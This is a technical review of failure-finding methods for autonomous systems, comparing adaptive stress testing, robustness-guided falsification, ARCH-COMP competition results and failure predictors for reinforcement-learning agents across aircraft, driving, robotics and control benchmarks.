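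The searches found several patterns of failure. At a limit of 4%, a steady push to the left was enough. At 3.5%, the aircraft had to swing right first and then sharply left, and with six options it swung back and forth. The testers saw from the images that the network was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. To check this, they replayed the disturbances from different points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in a gap. The original crash path therefore worked from only some starting points, and the testers could predict which ones from where the aircraft would cross the line.

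The deep-learning solver trained on many starting positions and headings, and the policy it learned could steer the aircraft off the taxiway from any of them. Tree search produced a path for only one start. Deep learning took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for tree search, so it is worth the extra time only if the tester needs results for several starts.

### What carried over

| Experiment | Made for the scenario | Failures reported | What was reused |
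|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | Airspace and pilot models, distance hint | 18 paths, four main kinds | First use |
| Three aircraft | Circular starting layout | 25 paths, two new kinds and three seen before | Simulator parts, solver settings |
| ACAS X against TCAS | Two-system reward, penalty for a known failure | 28 paths from 10 starts, three kinds described | Simulator, solver |
| TCAS against ACAS X | Nothing new | 39 paths from 22 starts, four kinds described | Everything except the search results |
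| Car at a crosswalk | Driver, pedestrian and sensor models, distance hint | One path per solver in each of three set-ups | General method; each set-up solved separately |
| Taxiing aircraft | Image changes from Marabou, strength limits, distance hint | Three patterns, one shared weakness | General method; one learned policy for many starts |

Researchers mostly reused the method and the code. NASA's current software package for AST, AdaStress, likewise provides the solvers and a standard way to connect them to a simulator, and the user supplies the rest.

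NASA researchers Lipkis and Agogino (2023) note in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that testers run many separate tree searches that share no information, which wastes a lot of computing. They add that the failures found in one search are typically very similar.

To address this, they learn a policy over many starts and use it to generate varied failures and estimate how likely those failures are. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), Lipkis and Agogino improve the sampling, but they test it on only two simple problems.

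Stress tests can differ considerably even between closely related systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (2022), Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a system for small drones that is closely related to ACAS X. They redefined a near-collision as passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which performed significantly better. Slides by Lipkis and Agogino describe a simulator with multirotor dynamics and a one-second response delay, and report that a learned policy caused failures 97% of the time. This rate can't be compared with the 18% for airliners, because the aircraft, the solver and the definition of failure all differ.

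A success on one system proves that AST can find a failure in that system, given the models and hint used. The more another system shares the first one's advantages, the more reason there is to expect AST to succeed there too. All three systems had a natural measure of distance to failure and episodes of at most about 100 steps. The car also had a known flaw. Nobody recorded how many hours the models took to build, so we can't tell from these experiments whether Pang and colleagues are right that adapting AST to a new scenario is hard.

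Three successes are also a small sample. A method that fails on 63% of systems would still succeed on all three of a randomly picked set about 5% of the time. Researchers did not pick these three at random, and they are less likely to publish a search that finds nothing.

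## Falsification of control benchmarks

Pang and colleagues criticize six works for each studying only one scenario. Two of these works, both on falsification, allow a direct check of that criticism because they ran the same search on more than one system. The searches looked for faults in software that shifts a car's gears, meters its fuel or keeps its distance from the car ahead. Engineers wrote these controllers by hand rather than training them, but the searches only supply inputs and read outputs, so they could test a trained agent in the same way.

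Unlike adaptive stress testing, falsification does not need a disturbance model p(x|s). The tester sets a range for each input, such as 0 to 100 for the throttle, and every input in that range counts equally. This saves a lot of modelling, but the failures may be unrealistic. In one case, Yamagata and colleagues broke a requirement by holding the throttle and brake fully down at the same time.

### Turning a requirement into a score

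The tester writes the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. For example, □[0,10] v < 120 means that the speed v stays below 120 throughout the first ten seconds. Robustness turns this yes-or-no statement into a number. At each moment the margin is 120 − v, and the robustness of the whole run is the smallest margin. Here are three runs in which the car accelerates throughout:

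| Run | Speed after 5 s | Speed after 10 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 112 | 8 |
| B | 85 | 118 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 123 | −3 |

Only run C violates the requirement, and only its score is negative. The scores also show that B came closer to a violation than A, so a search should try variations of B first.

Longer requirements combine such scores by fixed rules. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

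The rules for computing robustness can hide useful information from the search. One benchmark requirement is that the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in those four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 however fast the car goes. The score therefore gives the search no information about the car's speed unless the engine peaks below 3,035. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*.

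### Reinforcement learning as the falsifier

Older falsification methods choose the whole input before a run starts. Akazaki and colleagues instead trained a reinforcement learner that reacts during the run. In their gearbox tests, the learner observed the car's speed, engine speed and gear, and updated the throttle and brake every 1, 5 or 10 seconds.

The learner's reward at each step is exp(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness at that moment. Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but the goal of falsification is to minimize the lowest robustness in the run. The exponential aligns these goals because the lowest robustness dominates the sum of exp(−ρ). In the example above, the rewards at the tenth second are about −1.00 for A, −0.86 for B and +19 for C.

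When the system is far from a violation, this reward is almost flat. Margins of 30 and 60 both give −1 to twelve decimal places, so the reward barely distinguishes them. Rescaling the robustness may not fix this, since Yamagata and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0.125 to 4 on one model and found no significant difference.

Both studies used two deep-learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN. A3C trains one network to choose inputs and another to evaluate those choices. DDQN estimates the total future reward of each possible input and picks the input with the highest estimate. The baselines were simulated annealing, which makes random changes to an input and sometimes accepts a worse one, and the cross-entropy method, which gradually concentrates its sampling on inputs with low robustness.

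In 2018, Akazaki and colleagues tested nine requirements on one model, an automatic transmission. They gave each method 20 attempts per requirement, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. On a speed-limit requirement, DDQN succeeded in every attempt and A3C in 65%, while both baselines always failed. On two requirements about gear changes, cross-entropy, one of the baselines, did best, succeeding in 85% of attempts. The study did not include random testing.

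In 2020, Yamagata and colleagues added random testing and two more models. One is a line of five cars, with the tester driving the first and the others following simple rules for keeping their distance. The other is a Toyota fuel controller whose main requirement is to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near its target. The team did not tune the learners to any model, because settings that suit one system may not suit another.

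The table gives success rates within 200 simulations and, in brackets, the median number of simulations in successful attempts. The averages weight every requirement equally. The transmission figures are for inputs that change every second.

| Model and requirement | A3C | DDQN | Random | Cross-entropy | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars: average of 5 requirements | 85% | 82% | 20% | 67% | 18% |
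| Last two cars stay within 40 of each other | 100% (3) | 100% (3) | 0% | 100% (29) | 30% (128.5) |
| Transmission: average of 9 requirements | 59% | 78% | 44% | 41% | 20% |
| Speed stays at or below 160 | 37% (31) | 41% (89) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car stays in first gear for a second after shifting into it | 74% (6) | 51% (40) | 100% (25) | 86% (8) | 22% (52) |
| Fuel controller: average of 7 requirements | 56% | 39% | 94% | 87% | 74% |
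| Fuel error settles within a second of a pedal jump | 45% (30) | 0% | 100% (48) | 80% (53) | 80% (72) |

The two learners did best on the first two models and worst on the third, the fuel controller, where random testing beat both by a wide margin. Yamagata and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives the most stable performance overall, but their fuel-controller results contradict this. They suggest three reasons for those results: the failures may have no pattern to learn, the learners can observe almost nothing of the model's internal state, and the fuel error usually settles in much less than the five seconds between the learners' inputs.

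They tested the second explanation on the five cars by hiding the cars' positions, so that the learner received only the robustness value. Both algorithms then did no better than random testing. The cross-entropy method, which does not use the positions either, almost always broke three requirements that the restricted learners never broke. The learners therefore led on this model because they had information that the baselines lacked. Testers often don't have such information, as was the case for Lee and colleagues with the aircraft collision avoidance program.

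The time step also matters, and no single value suits every requirement. When Yamagata and colleagues lengthened the step from one second to ten on the transmission, DDQN's success rate at breaking an engine speed limit fell from 100% to 4%, but its success rate on the speed limit in the table rose from 41% to 100%. With the longer step, no method broke any of the three requirements about gear changes.

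### Building inputs from coarse to fine

The other falsification work has no trained model. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the preprint of the 2019 paper that Pang and colleagues cite. It builds each input from segments during which every control stays constant. For the transmission, the coarsest segments last 15 seconds and hold the throttle and the brake each at its minimum or maximum, which gives four choices. Finer levels add the midpoint, then the quarter points and so on, and use segments as short as 7.5 seconds.

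The search builds a tree in which each branch is one segment:

1. It picks a level at random. At first, the coarsest level has about a 50% chance and each finer level is half as likely as the one before. As the search rules out coarse segments, finer ones become more likely.
2. Within that level, it picks a segment that it has not tried, or returns to one that it has. When it returns, it may choose at random, or choose the segment with the lowest robustness so far or the one that led to the lowest robustness later.
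3. It adds the segment to the input and checks the result. If the requirement has failed, the search is over. If the requirement can no longer fail, the search starts a new input. Otherwise, it adds another segment.

Ernst and colleagues tested six requirements on the transmission and one on the fuel controller, with 50 attempts at each and up to 300 simulations per attempt. The tree search succeeded in all 350 attempts. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimizer, succeeded in 296 and random testing in 214.

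The largest gap was on the fuel controller, where the tree search needed 3.9 simulations on average and CMA-ES needed 121 when it succeeded. On one transmission requirement, CMA-ES succeeded in only 6 of 50 attempts, while random testing succeeded in 49. That requirement sets a minimum speed in fourth gear, so robustness is infinite until the car reaches that gear, and CMA-ES can't use it to compare inputs that never get there. CMA-ES was clearly faster on only one requirement, which sets a minimum speed in third gear.

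Starting with extreme inputs works well when extreme inputs cause the failures. Full throttle with no brake breaks a speed limit, and that combination is one of the tree search's first four choices. Ernst and colleagues also included a requirement that fails only if the car holds a speed between 50 and 60 for 20 seconds, which takes finer control. The tree search still succeeded every time but needed 86 simulations on average, ten times as many as for the speed limit.

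Pang and colleagues write that the earlier works "train models to predict a path reaching an unsafe state". This is wrong for the method of Ernst and colleagues, which only records which segments it has tried and how they scored. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, which they say wastes effort by learning what to do in every situation. The description fits A3C and DDQN better, although those networks choose one input at a time rather than predict a whole path.

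### How far the charge of a single scenario holds

Yamagata and colleagues tested 21 requirements on three models, and Ernst and colleagues tested seven on two, so neither study was limited to one scenario. The range is still narrow, because both studies used the transmission and fuel controller models, and every model is about driving.

Moving to a new model also took little redesign. The tester had to write new requirements and input ranges and choose a time step or, for the tree search, the number of levels and segments. The learning algorithms and their settings stayed the same. However, the learners' advantage over random testing disappeared on the fuel controller. This is the clearest evidence so far for the broader complaint that such methods generalize poorly, but it concerns search performance rather than setup effort.

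The learner also started again for each requirement, since the requirement determines the reward. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) reports that this was normal and that the leading methods discarded the results of earlier trials. Restarting added little computation here, because training and search were the same process and took at most 200 simulations. Pang and colleagues' criticism of the amount of training required therefore barely applies to these two studies. Their criticism that the methods look for only one path is fairer, since every attempt ended at the first violation.

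### The annual competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check control systems, has had a falsification category since 2017. Khandait and colleagues report on the 2026 edition, in which eight tools took part. The teams made ten attempts to falsify each requirement, each limited to 1,500 simulations. Since 2021, the organizers have also checked the submitted inputs independently, and *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) describes several issues found by the first round of checks.

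Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool, because "no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others". The table illustrates this with results for random testing and four of the tools. It gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those successful attempts.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ATheNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
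| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 0 |
| Transmission: car stays in fourth gear after shifting into it | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (119) |
| Five cars: last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (84) |
| Five cars: a wide first gap leads to a wide last gap | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (92) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 paced beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | No result | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (130) |

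GLLMPro uses a large language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs. It broke the speed limit with its first input in all ten attempts, presumably because it gives the model the signal names, which make full throttle an obvious guess. On the fourth-gear requirement, it needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also applies language models to falsification and uses the same transmission as its running example.

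ForeSee was designed to avoid the scale problem, but on the five cars it never broke one requirement that random testing broke in about 12 simulations.

CRLFal is the closest successor to Akazaki and Yamagata's work. It also uses deep reinforcement learning, but its reward measures how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. It succeeded in 158 of 160 attempts on the transmission and the five cars, using at most 100 simulations per attempt. The team reported no results for the fuel controller, so the competition does not show whether the new reward solves the problem the older learners had there.

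Small changes to a requirement can also change how hard it is to break. Random testing broke Ernst and colleagues' 30-second version of the speed limit in 43 of 50 attempts, but never broke the competition's 20-second version, even with five times as many simulations. Both tests used the same transmission and limit of 120, though their inputs differed. A ranking based on one version of a requirement may therefore not hold for another.

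No tool with results for the steam condenser, which has a neural network as its controller, found a violation. Part-X, a method that estimates what share of all possible inputs would cause a violation, gave an upper limit of 0.0027% with 95% confidence. Such estimates deserve little trust yet, because for one of the gear requirements Part-X gave an upper limit of zero even though it had found a violation in all ten attempts.

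The tools differ most in how much work they require for each scenario. For ATheNA, the team studied every model and wrote a separate scoring function for each requirement. The function for the speed limit steered the search toward high throttle and low brake, which is nearly the solution, but ATheNA still failed in all ten attempts. Khandait and colleagues say that tuning some tools for each experiment can be very time-consuming, which supports Pang and colleagues' complaint about scenario-specific design.

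Other tools reuse work between requirements. Waga's tool, FalCAuN, learns a simplified model of the system once and checks it against several requirements. ConBO-LS shares a single budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system. Neither tool reuses work between systems, so a tester who moves from the transmission to the pacemaker has to start again.

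## Predictors trained on the failures of weaker agents

An agent runs thousands or hundreds of thousands of times during training and often fails. A search that starts from scratch ignores these failures, but Uesato and colleagues use them to decide where to test the finished agent. Pang and colleagues object that this assumes weak and strong agents crash in similar ways. Other researchers have since produced some evidence on whether they do.

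### From training failures to a predictor

For each training episode, the tester records the starting condition x, a description θ of the agent at that point, and whether the agent failed. In this section, x means a starting condition, as in the paper, not a disturbance. In the driving task, θ is how far training has progressed. In the humanoid task, θ also includes how much random noise training added to the agent's actions to make it explore.

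A neural network then learns f(x,θ), an estimate of the probability that an agent described by θ will fail from start x. The tester sets θ to match the agent under test and, before each episode, draws n random starts and picks the one with the highest estimated probability of failure.

The predictor learns from weaker agents because the strong one fails too rarely to provide enough examples. If the median humanoid agent ran for as many episodes after training as it did during training, it would fall only about three times. Uesato and colleagues left out the earliest part of training, when an agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

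The humanoid predictor looks up the 32 most similar starts in its training data and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. If nothing in the data is similar, its estimate moves towards 50%, so the tester tries unfamiliar starts early. This can help the tester find new kinds of failure, but only when they begin from starts unlike those in the data.

### Estimating the failure rate with a poor predictor

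The same predictor can help to estimate how often the agent fails, using a technique called importance sampling. With θ fixed, the tester does the following:

1. Draw a start x at random and accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After all the tests, divide the total by the number of tests and multiply it by Z, the average of √f(x) over a large random sample of starts.

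Compared with random testing, this procedure tests each start √f(x)/Z times as often and counts each failure there as Z/√f(x) failures. The two factors cancel, so the estimate is right on average however poor the predictor is, as long as f(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose a driving agent crashes 10% of the time on each of two kinds of track, each making up 1% of all tracks, so that its true failure rate is 0.2%. The first kind has sharp bends, and weaker agents crashed there too. The second kind has long, gentle bends, where weaker agents did not crash. The predictor gives a risk of 10% for sharp bends and 0.01% for everything else, including the gentle bends.

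About 24% of the tests then go to sharp bends and 0.8% to gentle ones, slightly less than the 1% that gentle bends would get in random testing. In 500 tests, there is a 68% chance of no crash on a gentle bend, in which case the estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. A single crash on a gentle bend would raise it to about 0.36%. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run will probably give one that is too low.

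Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate the failure rate in this way. They suggest running random testing alongside the method and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

They also argue that their estimates would have varied much more if the predictor had missed important failures. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 episodes in driving and 15,000 in the humanoid task, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing. This is decent evidence, but a factor of three is a loose standard, because an estimate that missed half of all failures, as in the example, would still meet it. The method also needed fewer episodes than random testing at other levels of accuracy.

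### Five episodes instead of a thousand

Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task and measured the average number of episodes each method needed to find one failure. The table gives the result for the median agent, with the range over all five in brackets.

| Task | Predictor | Random testing | Replaying training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found |
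| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

Depending on the agent, testing with the predictor took 65 to 250 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving and 2,100 to 3,800 times fewer in the humanoid task. Training the predictor also takes time, so the overall speedup was smaller, at 27 times in driving and 61 times in the humanoid task.

The third method reruns the agent from every start that caused a failure during training, most recent first. For the median humanoid agent, this was 11 times faster than random testing, which suggests that old failures help predict new ones, but about 300 times slower than the predictor. One of the five agents had learned to handle every start that had caused it to fail, so the testers had to use random testing instead.

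Replay had little chance of finding crashes in driving because Uesato and colleagues had trained the car on sharper bends than those in the tests, and fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the tests. The predictor therefore learned almost entirely from tracks outside the test set. It still worked, so it transferred to at least one kind of new starting condition.

In the humanoid search, the researchers used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 saved versions of each agent, rather than testing the last one, because reliability rose and fell during training. The predictor's data may therefore have included failures of versions later than the chosen one as well as earlier ones.

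### Do strong agents fail where weak ones did?

Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain when the method should work. They write the probability that agent θ fails from start x as f(x,θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g(x) measures how hard the start is and h(θ) measures how prone the agent is to fail. If a weak agent's h is 1,000 times the final agent's, it fails 1,000 times as often from every start, so the predictor can learn which starts are hard from a thousandth as many episodes.

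Getting h wrong does little harm. If the predictor overestimates the final agent's risk by a factor of ten everywhere, the starts keep the same ranking and each gets the same share of tests.

This model assumes that the same starts are hard for every agent, so it rules out new failure modes. Suppose training has stopped the driving agent from crashing on sharp bends but has not fixed the new failure on gentle bends. The agent now fails in 0.1% of episodes, so random testing would find a crash in about 1,000 episodes. If the predictor still rates sharp bends as the most dangerous, the tester will keep choosing them, because almost every draw of 1,000 tracks will include one. Finding a crash on a gentle bend would then take over 20 million episodes.

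The predictor might learn from θ that sharp bends have become safer, but only if the late training data shows this clearly. Choosing every second test at random is a simpler safeguard and would find the crash in about 2,000 episodes.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly on real agents in *DreamTest*. They took 4,547 set-ups from the training log of an agent that parks a simulated car, and ran the final agent from each. It succeeded in 71 set-ups where the log recorded a failure and failed in 20 where the log recorded a success. The failure rate fell from 2.6% in the log to 1.4% for the final agent.

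These figures imply that the final agent still failed in about 40% of the set-ups that had defeated an earlier version, compared with under 0.5% of the rest, so a past failure very strongly predicted a later one. But about 30% of the final agent's failures came from set-ups where an earlier version had succeeded. Some of these failures may still belong to old failure modes, and noise during training may explain some of the changes from success to failure.

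The assumption therefore looks mostly right for this agent. Pang and colleagues' objection applies to the remaining failures, which a tester who relies on old data is more likely to miss.

### A second test, on a car's brakes

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the predictor on an agent that brakes for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. They found the predictor's performance had "high variance" depending on how training had gone. They attribute this to agents improving unevenly, which makes earlier failures less useful for predicting later ones. They give no figures for the variation between training runs.

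Their alternative was a Gaussian mixture, which fits several bell-shaped distributions to the starts that caused failures and draws new starts from those distributions. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, over 100 failures.

| Scenario | Random testing | Predictor | Gaussian mixture | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting speed varies | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
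| Speed and a patch of different friction vary | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The predictor again beat random testing by a factor of hundreds or more. But which of the two methods did better depended on the scenario, even though both scenarios involve the same basic task. Vardhan and Sztipanovits explain that the mixture does badly when the training failures lie far from the final agent's failures. In the first scenario, the predictor could probably extrapolate from speeds that had caused trouble to even higher ones. Just trying the highest speeds might have worked too, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits did not test that.

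Each scenario had its own separately trained agent and predictor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first scenario's predictor would have been useful in the second.

### Indago and a direct comparison

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built Indago, a tool that uses a predictor to improve a start step by step. This is less crude than drawing random starts and keeping the best one. Indago changes whichever part of the start most affects the predicted risk. One version uses hill climbing to repeatedly improve a single start, and another uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate a population of starts.

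Biagiola and Tonella compared Indago with the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues on three tasks: parking a car, walking as a humanoid and driving along a track. Each method proposed 100 starts. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
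| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Sampling looks much weaker here than in the original paper, partly because random testing already found a failure about once in 100 tests, so no method could have beaten it by more than a factor of about 100. In the original experiments, the median agent failed in about 20% of the chosen driving tests and 3% of the humanoid tests, compared with 5% and 1% here. The gap between these failure rates is much smaller than the gap in speed-ups. Biagiola and Tonella also used a stricter standard in these two tasks, counting a start as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs.

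The comparison tests ways of using a predictor, not the whole earlier method. Both sampling and Indago used Biagiola and Tonella's predictor, which takes the start as input but not θ. The two versions of Indago in the table also began from starts that had caused failures in training, an advantage that sampling lacked. With random starts, Indago found at most 8 failures in parking, compared with 13 for sampling, and its best version found 6 in driving, compared with 5 for sampling. Much of Indago's lead in driving therefore came from starting at old failures rather than from better search.

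The predictors were not very accurate. In parking, 24% of the failures they predicted were real, and they caught 17% of all failures. The figures for driving were 25% and 12%. The humanoid predictor was much better, at 62% and 48%, yet the humanoid searches found the fewest failures. These scores measure how well a predictor reproduces the training log, not how well it predicts where the final agent fails.

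In parking, simple replay beat every version of Indago. Biagiola and Tonella therefore also trained agents under easier conditions, so that the agents would overcome more of their early failures. Replay then found only one or two failures per task, while hill climbing from random starts found three. This means the predictor could still guide the search to failures near starts that the agent had mastered.

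A second kind of predictor did better still, with 3 failures in parking, 12 in the humanoid task and 10 in driving. It estimates how close the agent comes to failing, so it can learn from near misses. But the tester has to define closeness for each task. Biagiola and Tonella used the humanoid's height and the car's distance from the centre of the track. For parking, they used episode length, which gave no improvement.

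Indago also needed tuning for each task, which involved trying 36 combinations of network depth and amount of early training to ignore. The best predictor ignored the first 50% of training in parking, 10% in the humanoid task and 30% in driving. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on Indago by also rewarding differences between starting conditions.

### Scoring whole episodes

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) introduced STARLA, whose predictor scores a whole episode rather than a starting point. It groups states if the agent's estimates of the future reward from each action are about the same across them. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then estimates the episode's risk from the groups it visits.

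STARLA creates new episodes by joining the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same group of states. Occasionally, it alters a state and runs the agent from there. The search favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted risk or actions the agent is unsure about. At the end, STARLA runs the most promising episodes to see which are real.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two small standard problems: Cart-Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. STARLA found more failures than random testing on both problems with the same number of test episodes. The second row for each problem includes the random runs that STARLA needs before it can begin.

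| Problem | Test episodes | STARLA | Random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, earlier runs free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole, earlier runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, earlier runs free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, earlier runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

These gains are little evidence about rare failures, because random testing already found a failure in 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes. They are also a weak test of whether failures during training predict those of the final agent, because only 29% of the predictor's data for Cart-Pole and 18% for Mountain Car came from training. The rest came from runs of the final agent.

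The predictors had a precision and recall of 97% in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car, far above Indago's. But their task was easier, because they could use every state in the episode, including those just before the failure.

Some of the failures may also be artificial. If the agent departs from a planned episode, STARLA shows it the planned state instead of the real one to get it back on course. Pang and colleagues avoid this kind of mid-episode change.

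STARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, and the tester must adjust it for each problem. The setting that controls how coarsely it groups states was 1 for Cart-Pole and 500 for Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each problem.

### New situations and new tasks

None of these test generators reused a trained predictor on another task. In most cases, reuse would require a redesign. Uesato and colleagues' driving predictor takes in 12 numbers that describe a track, so it can't take a humanoid's pose as input. A tester can apply the same method to a new task, but needs the new agent's training log. If another company supplied the agent without one, the tester would have to collect failures some other way.

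Predictors have done better in new situations within the same task. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of small grid maps and tested them on unseen ones. Each map had a goal and a square of lava. A classifier learned from training which actions led straight into the lava, and blocked them during the tests. This reduced catastrophes on unseen maps. With more than 100 training maps, however, the agent reached the goal less often, possibly because the classifier was too cautious.

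They also tried CoinRun, a harder game in which an agent must jump over lava to reach a coin. Instead of testing the classifier there, they combined five agents. This had helped on the grid maps but did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. They suspect the problem was the delay between a bad jump and landing in the lava several steps later.

Disagreement among the five agents' estimates of future reward helped predict an accident one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. A tester who scores starting conditions has to predict much further ahead, often hundreds of steps.

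Xu and colleagues try to close that gap by training a model to predict how an episode unfolds. Their method, DreamTest, generates several complete episodes from the starting conditions alone and estimates how likely each is to end in failure. They kept the task and agent the same in each test but used unseen parking slots, vehicle positions outside the training range, larger changes to a humanoid's torso height, or roads with more total curvature. DreamTest ranked failures better than the best earlier predictor on all five test sets, by up to 145% in parking, 29% in the humanoid task and 44% in driving.

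The closest thing to a test on new tasks comes from robotics, where the predictor monitors an episode in progress. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such monitors on large robot-control models that can carry out many household or tabletop tasks. They trained each monitor on 50 episodes per task, then tested how well it predicted failures in both familiar and unseen tasks from the first quarter of an episode. The table compares their monitor, ActProbe, with SAFE-MLP, the strongest earlier one overall. A score of 100 means the monitor ranks every failed episode above every successful one, and 50 is no better than guessing.

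| Robot model and benchmark | SAFE-MLP: seen | SAFE-MLP: unseen | ActProbe: seen | ActProbe: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 77.3 | 58.9 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 80.9 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 74.2 | 61.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa (single-stage tasks) | 73.7 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 |

On average, SAFE-MLP lost about 12 points on unseen tasks and ActProbe lost about 2. SAFE-MLP reads the robot model's internal signals, which Huang and colleagues say mix the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene. ActProbe uses a description of the task and two simpler signals, the size of the robot's planned movements and the difference between each plan and the one before. These two signals mean much the same whether the robot is making coffee or putting away vegetables.

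A monitor of this kind can't replace a test generator, because it works only once an episode has begun. The seen and unseen tasks also came from the same benchmark. Still, the results suggest that a predictor's inputs strongly affect how well it transfers. A list of track bends or humanoid joint angles applies to only one task, so a predictor used to choose starting conditions would first need a way of describing them that works across several tasks.

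## Experiments that change one condition at a time

A new task usually brings a new agent, new starting conditions and a new simulator, so when a search does badly, it is hard to tell which change caused it. Controlled tests keep most of these fixed and change one. Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford, which helped to develop AST, ran a series of these tests between 2019 and 2023. Other groups have since tried reusing a trained adversary, a learned policy that chooses the disturbances.

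### One solver for a range of starts

In the 2018 car experiment, each starting set-up needed its own search. Koren and Kochenderfer's *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) trained one solver for a range of starts at a similar crosswalk, with the same simple driving software. The car started 26 to 44 metres away at 8.3 to 14 metres per second, about 25% either side of the original values. The pedestrian started 2 to 6 metres from the middle of the crosswalk and walked at up to 2 metres per second.

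The solver is a recurrent neural network that carries memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the starting conditions and its own last disturbance. Unlike the 2018 network, it doesn't need the simulator's state, because the disturbances control everything random in the simulation. The starting conditions and the disturbances so far therefore determine exactly where the car and the pedestrian are.

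Each training episode begins at a random point in the range, so what the network learns from one starting point also changes its choices at nearby ones. This helps if similar starting points require similar disturbances. For example, if the car starts a metre further back, the pedestrian may only have to step out a moment later.

Koren and Kochenderfer split the range of each of the five starting quantities in half, which gave 32 regions. They trained separate solvers at the centre of each region and compared them with the general solver at the same 32 points. A reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

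| Solver | Points with a crash | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per start | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| Older network, one per start | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Recurrent network, one for all starts | 25 | −148 | −99 |

The crashes the general solver found were more likely, but it missed seven points, while the separate recurrent networks missed two. Part of its lead in average reward may come from those misses, because each solver's average appears to include only the crashes it found. If the seven points it missed were the hardest, leaving them out raised its average.

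When Koren and Kochenderfer let the general solver start anywhere in each region and kept its best result, it found a crash in all 32 regions, with a best reward of −92. This was an easier test, because the other solvers had only one start per region. But it showed that the most likely crash began between the grid points, so a tester who checked only those points would have missed it.

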